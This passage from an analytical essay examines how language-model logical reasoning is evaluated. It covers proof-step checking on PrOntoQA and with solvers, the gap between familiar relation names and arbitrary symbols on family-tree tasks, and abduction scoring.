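The filter seems to have done little. Three of the five surviving chains contain invented facts. One of them makes Helga a parent of David and David a parent of Alina, who is actually his mother. All five reach the right answer, so the filter may have checked little more than the answers. The two-point difference between the random and filtered sets is smaller than the margin of error for 600 statements. The 15-point deficit of the hand-written set is too large to be chance on this tree, but it comes from one set of four examples and may not hold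 for other sets.

Even the hand-written set has small slips, though its derivations are sound. The great-aunt example gives the number of variable assignments as two but then lists four. Two of the four assign Emilia, Jonathan's mother, to D, and these fail because her parents aren't in the tree.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the hand-written examples improved ChatGPT's derivations. ChatGPT could have copied the careful method in the examples and produced more valid proofs, but still lost points for not ending with "True" or "False".

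### PrOntoQA: parsing a chain into proof steps

Researchers have to grade a model's steps to find out whether it reasons correctly. Saparov and He (2022) built the PrOntoQA benchmark to make this possible, in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. A typical question includes the premises that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, along with some irrelevant facts about mammals and vertebrates. The model must then determine whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous.

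A program generates each question from logical formulas by means of a simple grammar, and Saparov and He run the same grammar in reverse on the model's reply. This turns each sentence of the chain back into a formula. The program then checks whether the formula is provable from the earlier ones, and grades the step in three respects:

- Validity: a step is strictly valid if it follows by the one deduction rule that the correct proofs use, which goes from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore". It is broadly valid if it needs a further rule, as when a model merges two general statements into "cats are mammals". Otherwise it is invalid.
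- Atomicity: a step is atomic if it applies a rule exactly once. Going directly from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" skips a step.
- Utility: a step is misleading if it starts from facts in the correct proof but leads away from the proof. "Fae is a mammal" is true, but it does not help to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

A proof counts as correct if acceptable steps form a path from the premises to the conclusion, even if the chain contains invalid steps elsewhere. Saparov and He measured both proof accuracy, defined this way, and answer accuracy in 48 experiments with 400 questions each. Answer accuracy tracked proof accuracy poorly when every step on the path had to be strictly valid, atomic and useful. It tracked proof accuracy much better when skipped steps were allowed, and they concluded that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning. However, they compared averages for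 whole experiments, so a close match does not guarantee that any particular right answer rests on a valid proof.

The main model was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and its prompt included eight worked examples. On questions with five-step proofs and invented names, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These figures add to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly off. But its accuracy fell to chance on five-step questions when the sentences were in the reverse of the order the proof needed.

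The model struggled to choose among valid steps. In its incorrect proofs, the first mistake was most often a step that was valid but misleading. The longer the model then stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. The same pattern appeared when the worked examples demonstrated a search that backs out of dead ends.

The family trees pose the same difficulty. A reasoner working backwards from Jonathan can choose either of his parents. "Emilia is a parent of Jonathan" is true, but no proof that Amelie is his great-aunt uses it.

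A 2023 follow-up, PrOntoQA-OOD ("out of distribution"), tested more deduction rules and proofs longer or more complex than those in the prompt. The models of the time could combine rules they had seen separately, but they had trouble with proofs longer than the examples. They also needed explicit examples to use proof by cases or proof by contradiction.

### Checking steps with a solver

PrOntoQA's parser depends on sentences that follow a fixed grammar. Later systems use a language model to translate free text into logic and then a solver to check the result.

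In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate the premises, the conclusion and each reasoning step into first-order logic, a formal language with variables and quantifiers such as "for all". Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, labelled each step true if the premises proved it, false if they refuted it, and unknown otherwise. A second check tested whether the true steps alone were enough to prove the conclusion.

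This makes it possible to distinguish right answers with a sound proof from right answers without one. In one printed example, GPT-3.5 had to judge the conclusion that Fiona is not big. It instead proved that Anne is big, and its answer happened to be right. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 invented a fact that its proof needed. Conversely, GPT-4o correctly derived that Bob is white but then gave the wrong final answer.

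The second check, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, is fairly lenient because it does not exclude a step that merely states the conclusion. The model-written great-aunt chain ends by stating that r14(Amelie, Jonathan) is true, which the tree proves. The chain could therefore pass as a valid proof with a few wrong steps, although it never derives its conclusion.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test, requiring every step to follow from earlier steps or from premises that a language model finds in the source text or in common sense. If any step fails, the whole chain fails. The great-aunt chain should fail at its first claim, because no fact in the tree makes Amelie a parent of Thomas.

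Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 75.8% of the ProofWriter questions correctly, but only 45.2% of its chains passed verification. Of those that passed, 94.1% had the right answer. It follows that about 61% of the failed chains also had the right answer, and that 44% of all right answers came with a chain that did not pass verification.

The system can fail a sound chain, so not all of these chains were faulty. When Feng and colleagues removed the component that looks for supporting premises, the pass rate on the same questions dropped to 3.3%. On tax-law questions, the full system passed only 15.2% of the chains, although 80.0% of the answers were right. A failure is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, though a pass is good evidence that it is right.

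Translation is also the main weakness of the system that uses Vampire. Zheng and colleagues could not evaluate 32% of the replies on FOLIO, a set of human-written problems in more natural English, compared with about 1% on PrOntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter.

A cheaper method is to ask a language model to judge the steps, but its reliability depends on how much the model has to work out for itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges against their own system on hand-labelled steps. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels true, false and unknown. On ProofWriter, their system averaged 91.2%, GPT-4o 49.4% and DeepSeek-R1 42.4%. The two language models often rejected correct steps that depended on several premises.

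In contrast, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* that GPT-4.1-mini, used as the judge, was over 98% accurate on 200 hand-checked steps. They extract each step's premises and conclusion first, so the judge has only one small inference to check. The two figures also use different measures, so the gap between them overstates the difference in reliability.

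*SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that tries to separate translation errors from reasoning errors. It translates each step into a small program in the logic language Prolog, then checks the program for defects, such as variables that should have a value but don't, before testing the logic. If the program is badly formed, the system reports a translation error. If the logic fails, it reports which step failed and why.

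Steps over a knowledge graph are much easier to check. In the family trees, a claim such as r3(Thomas, Alina) is already formal, and a program can look it up among the 63 facts. Checking ChatGPT's and GPT-4's replies in the deduction task this way would have shown how many of the right answers had a valid derivation.

### What has changed with reasoning models

Answer accuracy on PrOntoQA no longer distinguishes strong models. Zhou and colleagues tested models on its 500 hardest five-step questions. GPT-4o scored 98.8% with a direct prompt and 98.6% with chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% with both.

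Zheng and colleagues graded 10,830 replies from five general models and five reasoning models. The two groups had similar answer accuracy on PrOntoQA-OOD, but the reasoning models gave valid proofs much more consistently. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's chains on that benchmark gave a complete proof with no wrong steps. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, often reached the right answer without a valid proof. On ProofWriter's five-step questions, even reasoning models produced some incomplete or invalid chains.

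Training can also improve answers and derivations to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions written in plain English or in one of three symbolic styles. On FLD, a set of deduction problems with up to 19 steps, plain English gave the highest accuracy, 67.5%, against 52.8% to 66.7% for the symbolic styles. But the models trained on symbolic styles wrote cleaner chains, less often including redundant steps or applying several rules at once.

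The share of correct derivations can be much lower than the share of correct steps, because one wrong step can invalidate a whole derivation. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) reports both figures for derivations over formal classifications, including the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT. In one test condition, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 8B got 49.4% of the steps right but only 14.0% of the derivations. OpenAI's o4-mini got 97.2% of the steps and 93.5% of the derivations right. Its derivations averaged 7.9 steps, so if its errors were independent, only about 80% of the derivations would have been correct (0.972^7.9). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few derivations.

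Much harder tests require the model to write a proof that a program can check. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models this way with a benchmark called ProofGrid. Most of the proofs are in a small formal language whose rules fit into a short prompt. The problems use uninterpreted symbols, so world knowledge does not help.

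Models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can differ widely in how well they write proofs. On MATH-500, which grades only final answers, GPT-4.1 scores 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On ProofGrid's introductory proof-writing task, they score 35%, 94% and 49%, respectively. Newer models do well on several of the basic tasks, but in May 2026 no model could solve the hardest ones.

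Arkoudas and Batzoglou used a proof checker that tolerates minor notation errors and finds the first substantive one. They found that leading models often plan a proof surprisingly well but make mistakes in carrying it out. This is nearly the reverse of the 2022 finding that InstructGPT carried out single steps well but chose badly among them. The tasks are too different to compare directly, since a PrOntoQA step is one short English sentence and a ProofGrid step must be exact in a formal language. Still, poor planning is no longer clearly the main weakness.

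Models also frequently write an inference in a proof and then reject the same inference when it is presented alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and found it even in top models. These errors do not come from a failure to learn the rule, and checking each step separately might catch many of them.

*SymStep* (2026) describes a system that uses a symbolic program, not the model itself, to make such checks while the model is still reasoning. Because a model can make only correct deductions and still repeat itself without making progress, the system also gives the model the next unknown to work on.

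*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver during training and rewards the model for steps that follow from the problem and add something new, so restating the premises earns no reward. The reward also depends on whether the steps are consistent with the final solution. The method applies to puzzles with exactly one solution, where each new deduction narrows the possibilities. It might work less well on family trees, where "Emilia is the mother of Jonathan" is new, true and consistent with the answer, but useless for proving that Amelie is his great-aunt.

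## Familiar relation names and arbitrary symbols

In the family-tree test, the rule for mothers reads either

parentOf(x, y) ∧ female(x) → motherOf(x, y)

or, in arbitrary symbols,

r3(x, y) ∧ r2(x) → r6(x, y)

When a model is given the whole rule, it should not matter logically whether the relation is named motherOf or r6. Renaming every relation consistently throughout the facts, rules and question does not change which statements follow. The conventional program for deduction scores 100% whatever names the relations have.

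For a language model, the effect of the names is a difference between two scores:

name gap = accuracy with familiar names − accuracy with arbitrary symbols

A reasoner that used only the supplied rules would perform equally well with familiar relation names and arbitrary symbols. Better performance with familiar names could mean that the names help, because the model learned what "mother" means in training, or that the symbols hurt, because they are hard to read, copy and tell apart.

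### The case for "semantic reasoners"

Tang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that language models are semantic reasoners, which rely on the meanings of words, and not symbolic reasoners, which apply rules by their form. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a conclusion follows depends only on the form of the facts and rules, so a model that applies the rules should do as well with r6 as with motherOf.
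2. A language model has learned from its training text how words such as "mother", "sister" and "aunt" go together. These associations can produce the right answer through what Tang and colleagues call a "superficial logical chain", without any use of the rule.
3. Replacing the words with symbols removes the associations but keeps the rules. If scores fall, the associations were contributing to them.
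4. Removing the rules but keeping the words does the reverse. If scores hold up, the supplied rules were contributing little.
5. Shuffling the words, so that the associations contradict the rules, should not mislead a model that follows the rules.

For the shuffled version, the experimenters gave each relation the name of another. They replaced "mother" with "sister", "parent" with "brother" and "female" with "male", so the rule for mothers became

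brotherOf(x, y) ∧ male(x) → sisterOf(x, y)

This makes no sense as a claim about families, but it can still be used as a rule. The table gives deduction scores in percent for few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

| Condition | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names, rules supplied | 71.8 | 90.0 |
| Familiar names, rules removed | 70.1 | 90.4 |
| Shuffled names, rules supplied | 48.9 | 73.4 |
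| Arbitrary symbols, rules supplied | 53.7 | 67.6 |

The table probably covers only the first of the ten trees, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

GPT-4 scored 90.0% with familiar relation names, but it did equally well when the prompt contained no rules, so it may have ignored the rules when they were there. The 90.0% is therefore weak evidence that it can apply 28 rules to 63 facts. Only the symbol condition requires a model to use the supplied rules, since nothing else in the prompt or in its training defines a symbol such as r12. GPT-4 scored 67.6% in that condition, which is above chance. If it validly derived some answers and guessed the rest with 50% success, it derived about 35% of them.

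GPT-4 may still have been reasoning when it produced this result. A model can use what it already knows about aunts in place of a rule, but to decide whether Lisa is Bob's aunt, it must still find Carol among dozens of parent facts and check that she connects Lisa to Alice. In a further test on one tree, with only the relevant facts in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 78.2% without rules and 72.7% with them. Tang and colleagues infer that a model's internal knowledge works better than external rules. However, the stray variables in the English rules may have misled ChatGPT, so a correct set of rules might not have lowered its score.

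Tang and colleagues summarise shuffled names as worse than symbols. That is true of ChatGPT, by 4.8 points, but GPT-4 scored 5.8 points higher with shuffled names. If GPT-4 relied mainly on word meaning, misleading words should be worse than meaningless ones. It must have followed many of the absurd rules that shuffling produced, and it apparently handled "sister" better than r6 even when "sister" meant mother. Real words may be easier to tell apart than 30 labels that differ by a digit.

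Tang and colleagues contrast language models with humans, who they say usually solve complex logical problems by deliberate symbolic reasoning. But *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) notes in a review of earlier experiments that people also tend to judge an argument partly by its content. Language models showed the same bias in tests with syllogisms (two-premise arguments of the kind "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"), where they tended to accept plausible conclusions as valid whether or not they followed.

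### People's names, relation names and notation

Relation names help ChatGPT more than people's names do. On one family tree, 69.3% of its direct answers were correct with the original names. Replacing only people's names with labels such as e1 lowered the score to 63.6%, replacing only the relation names lowered it to 54.5%, and replacing both lowered it to 57.5%. Tang and colleagues say that renaming people has little effect, but this holds only when the relations are already symbols. First names probably help because most reveal a person's gender, which the model would otherwise have to look up.

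The main comparison also changes the notation, using English for the familiar names and logical notation for the symbols. The table gives ChatGPT's scores in percent on one tree with all six combinations.

| Relation names | Notation | Direct | Zero-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | English | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| Familiar | Logical | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Arbitrary symbols | English | 49.0 | 51.1 |
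| Arbitrary symbols | Logical | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Shuffled | English | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Shuffled | Logical | 52.6 | 54.4 |

With direct answers, ChatGPT scores 16.7 points higher with familiar relation names than with symbols if one picks the better notation for each, as Tang and colleagues did. The gap is 8.8 points with logical notation throughout and 20.3 points with English throughout. A familiar word therefore helps ChatGPT much more in an ordinary sentence, where the model can draw on what it has learned about language. "Alice is r1 of Bob" has English grammar but gives the model no such help. In logical notation, the shuffled names did about as well as the symbols.

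Sun and colleagues, who built RuleBench, also found that models usually do better with English rules than with rules in first-order logic. One of the largest differences was on the CLUTRR family stories with two distractors in the prompt, where GPT-4o scored 62.7% with English rules and 43.1% with logical ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 54% with either. More recent models, tested on RuleWorld with a thousand rules in the prompt, do not consistently score higher with one format, so the advantage of English may depend partly on the model's age.

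Tang and colleagues also tried random strings of letters as relation names. Compared with names like r1 and r2, these strings lowered ChatGPT's score by 1.7 to 2.6 points under three prompts and raised it by 0.6 points under a fourth. These differences are too small to mean much. The printed replies are more informative, because ChatGPT treated the strings as misspelled words and made up meanings for them. It read "yufevh", which stood for "parent of", as friendship, and "ntoea", which stood for "female", as "not outgoing". From these it concluded that Emily is jealous of Nico and marked the statement as true. The answer was correct because the string it read as jealousy stood for "mother of".

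In another reply, ChatGPT answered wrongly because it invented meanings for the symbols instead of only manipulating them. The statement icers(Jonathan, David) means that Jonathan is David's uncle, which is true because Jonathan's sister Alina is David's parent. ChatGPT took "atis", which stood for "male", to mean "artist". After several steps about artists and influence, it answered False on the grounds that David is not an ice skater.

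### Ordinary words with false rules

RuleBench tests whether models follow rules that contradict what they learned in training. Sun and colleagues replaced each rule's conclusion with a random wrong answer and scored that answer as correct. For example, a rule that should end in "uncle" might end in "daughter".

When the rules became false, GPT-4o's accuracy on CLUTRR fell from 81.2% to 37.5% with only the needed rule in the prompt, and from 65.5% to 5.5% with two distractors added. With a single rule, it fell even more on SALAD, the harmful-text dataset, from 99.7% to 8.2%. It hardly changed on the Chinese criminal cases, from 98.2% to 97.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on CLUTRR with false rules than with true ones. It may copy the conclusion when it has only one rule.

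Sun and colleagues plausibly infer that part of the benefit of supplying true rules comes from the model's own knowledge. The low scores are weaker evidence that GPT-4o can't follow rules, because it may have recognised that the rule was wrong and answered correctly from what it knew, which this test counts as a failure. One of the prompts they print tells the model to choose "the correct rule", which arguably excludes a false one.

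Misleading words also affect performance on tasks where nothing casts doubt on the instructions. *Semantic Deception* (2025) replaced digits and arithmetic operators with new symbols, some of which were real words with misleading meanings. These words made models noticeably worse at very simple sums. Two of the four models tested were reasoning models.

### Made-up words with definitions

Arbitrary symbols are hard partly because a model has to work out from the rules what they stand for. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) removes this difficulty by defining each made-up word in plain English. Its test has 500 small family graphs, each written in two versions. For one graph, the first version states in ordinary English that Julia is a sibling of Ben, who is Eric's parent, and gives the gender of all three. The second gives the same genders, explains that nuk(x, y) means x is a parent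 of y and wug(x, y) means x and y are siblings, and then states nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). Both versions ask how Julia is related to Eric, and the answer is "aunt".

The prompts contain no rule for "aunt" or the other 14 possible answers, so models have to use what they know about families, as in the removed-rules condition of the 2023 experiments. Pashby's test therefore measures whether a model can use a familiar concept when the facts are stated in unfamiliar words, a narrower question than whether it can apply an unfamiliar rule.

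Pashby ran four models from 2026, three on a single consumer graphics card and the fourth, Qwen3.8-Max, hosted by Alibaba. For two of the local models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B, Pashby switched off reasoning, asked for the relation alone and allowed at most 16 tokens. The other two models had looser limits, but each reply was a single line. An answer counted only if it was one of the 15 accepted terms. The table gives accuracy in percent and the number of graphs that a model solved in only one version.

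| Model | Familiar words | Made-up words | Gap (points) | Solved only with familiar words | Solved only with made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 203 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 | 135 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 | 64 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 32 | 5 |

All four gaps are far larger than chance would produce, but two need qualification. Qwen3.8-27B often gave answers that were not on the permitted list, such as "grandchild". It gave a permitted term for 394 graphs in familiar words but only 253 in made-up ones. Of those permitted answers, 82.0% were right in familiar words and 57.3% in made-up ones, although the two percentages cover different sets of graphs. Qwen3.8-Max's gap comes almost entirely from great-aunts and great-uncles. On the other 434 graphs, it solved 428 in familiar words and 422 in made-up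 ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

One printed failure shows that a model can apply a definition correctly and still give the wrong answer. Adam and Kevin are married, and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models gave this answer when the facts were in ordinary words. When "fep" meant marriage and "wug" meant parenthood, three answered "husband" and Gemma 4 26B answered "brother-in-law". "Husband" correctly describes Adam's relation to Kevin, but the question was about Adam and Iris. The three models that gave this answer seem to have used only the fact about the marriage.

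The two versions differ in more than their words. The made-up version is longer because of the definitions, has more formal syntax, and may present its facts in a different order. Pashby therefore attributes the gap to the presentation as a whole. Most conditions were also run only once, at a setting that allows some randomness.

### Reasoning budgets and answer lists

A reasoning budget caps the tokens a model can use for reasoning before it must answer. Pashby ran all four models with reasoning off and with budgets from 32 to 512 tokens. The table compares the two ends of the range, in percent.

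| Model | Familiar, off | Made-up, off | Familiar, 512 | Made-up, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.2 | 39.8 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.8 | 82.4 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

With 512 tokens, the gap nearly closed in the three local models because accuracy rose much more on the made-up words than on the familiar ones. Qwen3.8-27B gained 45.0 points on the made-up words. For Qwen3.8-Max, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, partly because its accuracy on the familiar words fell.

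With a reasoning budget of 32 tokens, all four models did worse on the made-up words than with reasoning switched off, and Gemma 4 26B did even worse with 64. A likely cause is that some models could still work through the problem in their replies when reasoning was off. About 40% of the replies from Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B in this condition ran to several lines. With a budget of 32 tokens, a model may have to stop partway through translating the facts.

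Ariel and colleagues described this problem with requested baselines, and it also made the name gap look smaller. For Gemma 4 26B, the gap was 15.4 points with no limit on output length and 26.6 points under the 16-token limit. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 32.4 and 35.6 points, a difference within the margin of error.

The wording of the question also mattered. Pashby added irrelevant relatives to the graphs and asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B the same questions in three ways, all with reasoning off. The scores, in percent, are not comparable with the ones above because the graphs are harder.

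| Model | How the model answers | Familiar | Made-up | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Freely | 92.0 | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | With the 15 allowed terms listed | 95.6 | 91.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | With a letter code for each term | 99.4 | 99.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Freely | 61.2 | 49.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | With the 15 allowed terms listed | 78.8 | 88.6 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | With a letter code for each term | 87.2 | 89.0 | −1.8 |

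Listing the possible answers added 35 points to Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the made-up words, with the facts and definitions unchanged. The list may have let the model use the familiar vocabulary again, so that the model only had to match a path to one of 15 words. It also ruled out answers that are correct English but not on Pashby's list, which probably explains part of Qwen3.8-27B's gain. A model that couldn't combine nuk and wug at all would not have gained so much from a list that mentions neither.

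Language models have difficulty chaining facts without writing out the intermediate steps, even when the relations have familiar names. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, gave Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented families and asked about each link separately before asking the full question. The model got every link right in 17 cases, but still got the full question wrong in 11 of them. In their main test, which uses real historical dates, chain of thought cut such failures by a factor of three to five.

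### Missing ability or extra translation

One possible explanation for the name gap is that language models lack a general ability to use rules and do well with familiar names because they already know how families work. Another is that they can use rules, but most reliably in familiar vocabulary, so they first have to translate symbols. Written reasoning lets them do that translation, so under the second explanation the gap should shrink as models write out more reasoning, while under the first, more reasoning should help little and the gap should remain.

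The 2023 results are consistent with the ability to translate symbols being missing or at least very unreliable. With symbols, GPT-4 gained little from the step-by-step phrase and nothing from worked examples, although its replies had no stated length limit, so it had room to translate them. ChatGPT's printed chains of thought also had room, but they contain facts that are not in the tree and relations such as "artistic alliance".

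Pashby's results with 512-token budgets fit the translation explanation much better. Pashby considers the objection that the models may have one procedure for combining relations, which works equally well once they have translated the made-up words. Pashby replies that the results allow for this, but that translating is part of solving the problem, so a model that does it unreliably is still sensitive to how the problem is presented. That is a fair description of the whole model, but the distinction matters for choosing a prompt, because more reasoning can fix a translation problem but not a missing ability.

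Pashby's test supplies English definitions for the terms in its rules, so it cannot show whether models can use rules whose terms have none. Tests with games and planning problems come closer to testing this. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the complete rules of 35 games in a formal language much like the if-then rules of a knowledge graph. The models had to work out the state of a game after five moves. The table shows how often, in percent, they got every fact in the final state right.

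| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 |
| Numbered placeholders (term1, term2) | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 |
| Unrelated dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9 to 21 points but still got most of the games right, so it could follow rules stated in arbitrary terms. All three models did worst with dictionary words, as one would expect if models can't fully ignore what a word means. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap between original names and placeholders grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten. Both readings are consistent with this, because a small error rate at each step, whether in translating or in applying rules, adds up over a long chain.

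Even with the original names, word meaning could cause mistakes. The rules for a game about farmers omitted the condition that a player who buys or grows one item loses goods of another type. The Gemini models assumed the condition anyway and got the state wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked directly whether the rules contained mistakes, so it could read the rules as written but didn't do so when applying them.

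Models also do worse on planning problems when familiar names are replaced, but the gap is shrinking quickly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested whether models could find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, first with ordinary names and then with random strings for every action, object and relation. Of 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with strings. DeepSeek-R1 went from 157 to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, as the translation reading predicts. In a smaller test, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed a block-stacking problem step by step, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused, but it proposed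 more malformed or impossible actions.

For some reasoning models and tasks, the names make almost no difference. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) asks questions such as how region x can relate to region z, given how x relates to y and y to z. This task is close to composing two facts on a path. OpenAI's o1 did about equally well whether the relations had English names, symbols or made-up words. On one set of eight relations, it scored 80% even with the names swapped, so that the name for "equal" meant "touching". But it also scored 81% on that set when the prompt didn't describe the relations at all, so it had evidently learned much of this material in training.

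The direct way to separate the readings is to stop a model from translating and see whether it can still solve the problem. Pashby told models not to translate into familiar language, but they did so anyway. The traces that Corrêa and colleagues inspected provide an indirect test. In four of the eight kinds of planning problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly worked out which problem lay behind the random strings, for example by recognising a box-pushing puzzle as Sokoban. It never did so in the other four. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved from 104 to 97 in the first group and from 141 to 134 in the second, so it did not need to know what the symbols stood for to use them correctly.

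## Abduction: finding the rule and facts that explain an observation

In Tang and colleagues' abduction task, the model is given a statement such as "Lisa is Bob's aunt" and must name the rule and the facts from which it follows. The model therefore has to produce a proof, whereas it could answer a true-or-false question about a family tree correctly without finding one. Worked examples helped GPT-4 much more on this task than in deduction, but that result doesn't hold for every task that researchers call abduction.

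### Two tasks with one name

In Peirce's later work, abduction starts from a surprising fact. If that fact would be a matter of course were some hypothesis true, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* notes that Peirce used the word both for forming a hypothesis and for choosing one. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman described the related idea of inference to the best explanation, in which people accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The survey treats abduction as generating candidate explanations and then selecting the best.

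Abduction can reach a wrong conclusion even if the evidence is right. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, use the rule that all eight-year-old children are in primary school and the fact that Jordan is in primary school. Abduction leads to the explanation that Jordan is eight, but Jordan might be seven.

The Symbolic Tree task has no such uncertainty because the tree contains every relevant fact, and the model only has to find a proof. If the tree omitted the facts about Lisa's parents, she could be the sister of either Bob's mother or his father. The rules alone would not determine which, so the model would have to judge which is more plausible.

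Benchmarks often combine the two tasks. The abductive datasets that Xu and colleagues used include everyday stories, where a model picks or writes a likely explanation, and small sets of rules in English. They found that, relative to the best specialised systems, three early models (OpenAI's text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and Google's Bard) did best at deduction and worst at induction. They suggest that deduction and abduction resemble ordinary language tasks, in which a model supplies a missing fact. They compared the three kinds of inference using only zero-shot results, so the comparison doesn't show how worked examples affect performance.

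### Deduction run backwards

Explaining that Lisa is Bob's aunt takes five steps in the Symbolic Tree test, where the aunt rule mentions only parenthood and gender:

1. Look up the rule with auntOf in its head. There is only one.
2. Match the head to the observation, which gives A = Lisa and D = Bob.
3. Search for a parent of Lisa who has another child who is a parent of Bob. Carol is a parent of both Lisa and Alice, and Alice is a parent of Bob, so B = Carol and C = Alice.
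4. Check the remaining condition, that Lisa is female.
5. Write down the number of the rule and the numbers of the four facts.

The first four steps are the same ones a reasoner takes to verify the statement in deduction, so this kind of abduction is deduction run backwards from the conclusion. It is a lookup followed by a path search, which is why the conventional program scores 100%. If the theory also had a rule that an uncle's wife is an aunt, the model would have to try both rules, and it would need a way to compare explanations only if both fitted.

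Abduction is easier than deduction in one respect. The observation is always true, so the search always succeeds, whereas in deduction a reasoner must try every binding before it can reject a false statement. But the scoring for abduction is much stricter. Choosing one of 28 rules and four of 63 facts allows about 16.7 million answers to the aunt question, and usually only two are right, one through Carol and one through her husband.

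### Scores on the family trees

The table gives proof accuracy in percent. ChatGPT's few-shot scores appear twice because the main results and the appendix disagree.

| Model | Relation names | Direct | Zero-shot chain of thought | Few-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Arbitrary symbols | 1.5 | 4.9 | 18.2 (appendix: 9.8) |
| GPT-4 | Arbitrary symbols | 25.0 | 31.2 | 44.2 |
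| ChatGPT | Familiar names | 2.9 | 3.4 | 21.8 (appendix: 9.8) |
| GPT-4 | Familiar names | 27.3 | 33.4 | 69.2 |

The appendix lists ChatGPT's few-shot scores for each of the ten trees. With symbols, the scores range from 7.4% to 14.3%, so their average cannot be 18.2%. With familiar names, the highest score is 13.2%, so the average cannot be 21.8%. The lower figures are therefore safer to use as the ten-tree averages, and by those figures ChatGPT did no better with familiar names than with symbols.

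The higher figures may come from a separate run on a single tree. All but one of ChatGPT's scores on the first tree fit a test of 308 observations (1.95%, for example, is 6 out of 308). The two disputed scores and all six GPT-4 scores in the table also correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 308. If GPT-4 was tested on only one tree, each of its scores has a standard error of up to three percentage points.

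"Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4's score by about six points with both symbols and familiar names. Each gain is a little less than twice its standard error, but together they suggest a real effect. With symbols, the phrase raised ChatGPT's score on all ten trees, though only to 4.9% on average. With familiar names, it raised the score on six trees, lowered it on three and left one unchanged.

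Worked examples had a far larger effect on GPT-4. Compared with the step-by-step phrase alone, they raised its score by 13.0 points with symbols and 35.8 points with familiar names. In deduction, the same change lowered its score by 3.5 points with symbols and raised it by 4.9 points with familiar names.

### Why worked examples help most here

The examples show how to lay out an answer, which matters when the score requires an exact match. Without them, the model has only the instruction to select "a few facts" and answer with their numbers. A person explaining why Lisa is Bob's aunt would probably mention Carol and Alice but leave out that Lisa is female, since her name makes it obvious, and that answer would score zero.

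Two of the five printed examples correct this omission. One explains why Stefan is Emily's father, written as r5(Stefan, Emily). It first names the father rule and the fact that Stefan is Emily's parent, then adds that Stefan is male and includes that fact in the final list. The other, about a son, does the same.

The examples also demonstrate a procedure, which is to name a rule, copy it out along with the facts, explain how the facts match it, and end with the list of numbers. All five examples use rules with at most three conditions, for a mother, a father, a son, a brother and a grandfather. The models had to extend the procedure to rules with up to seven conditions.

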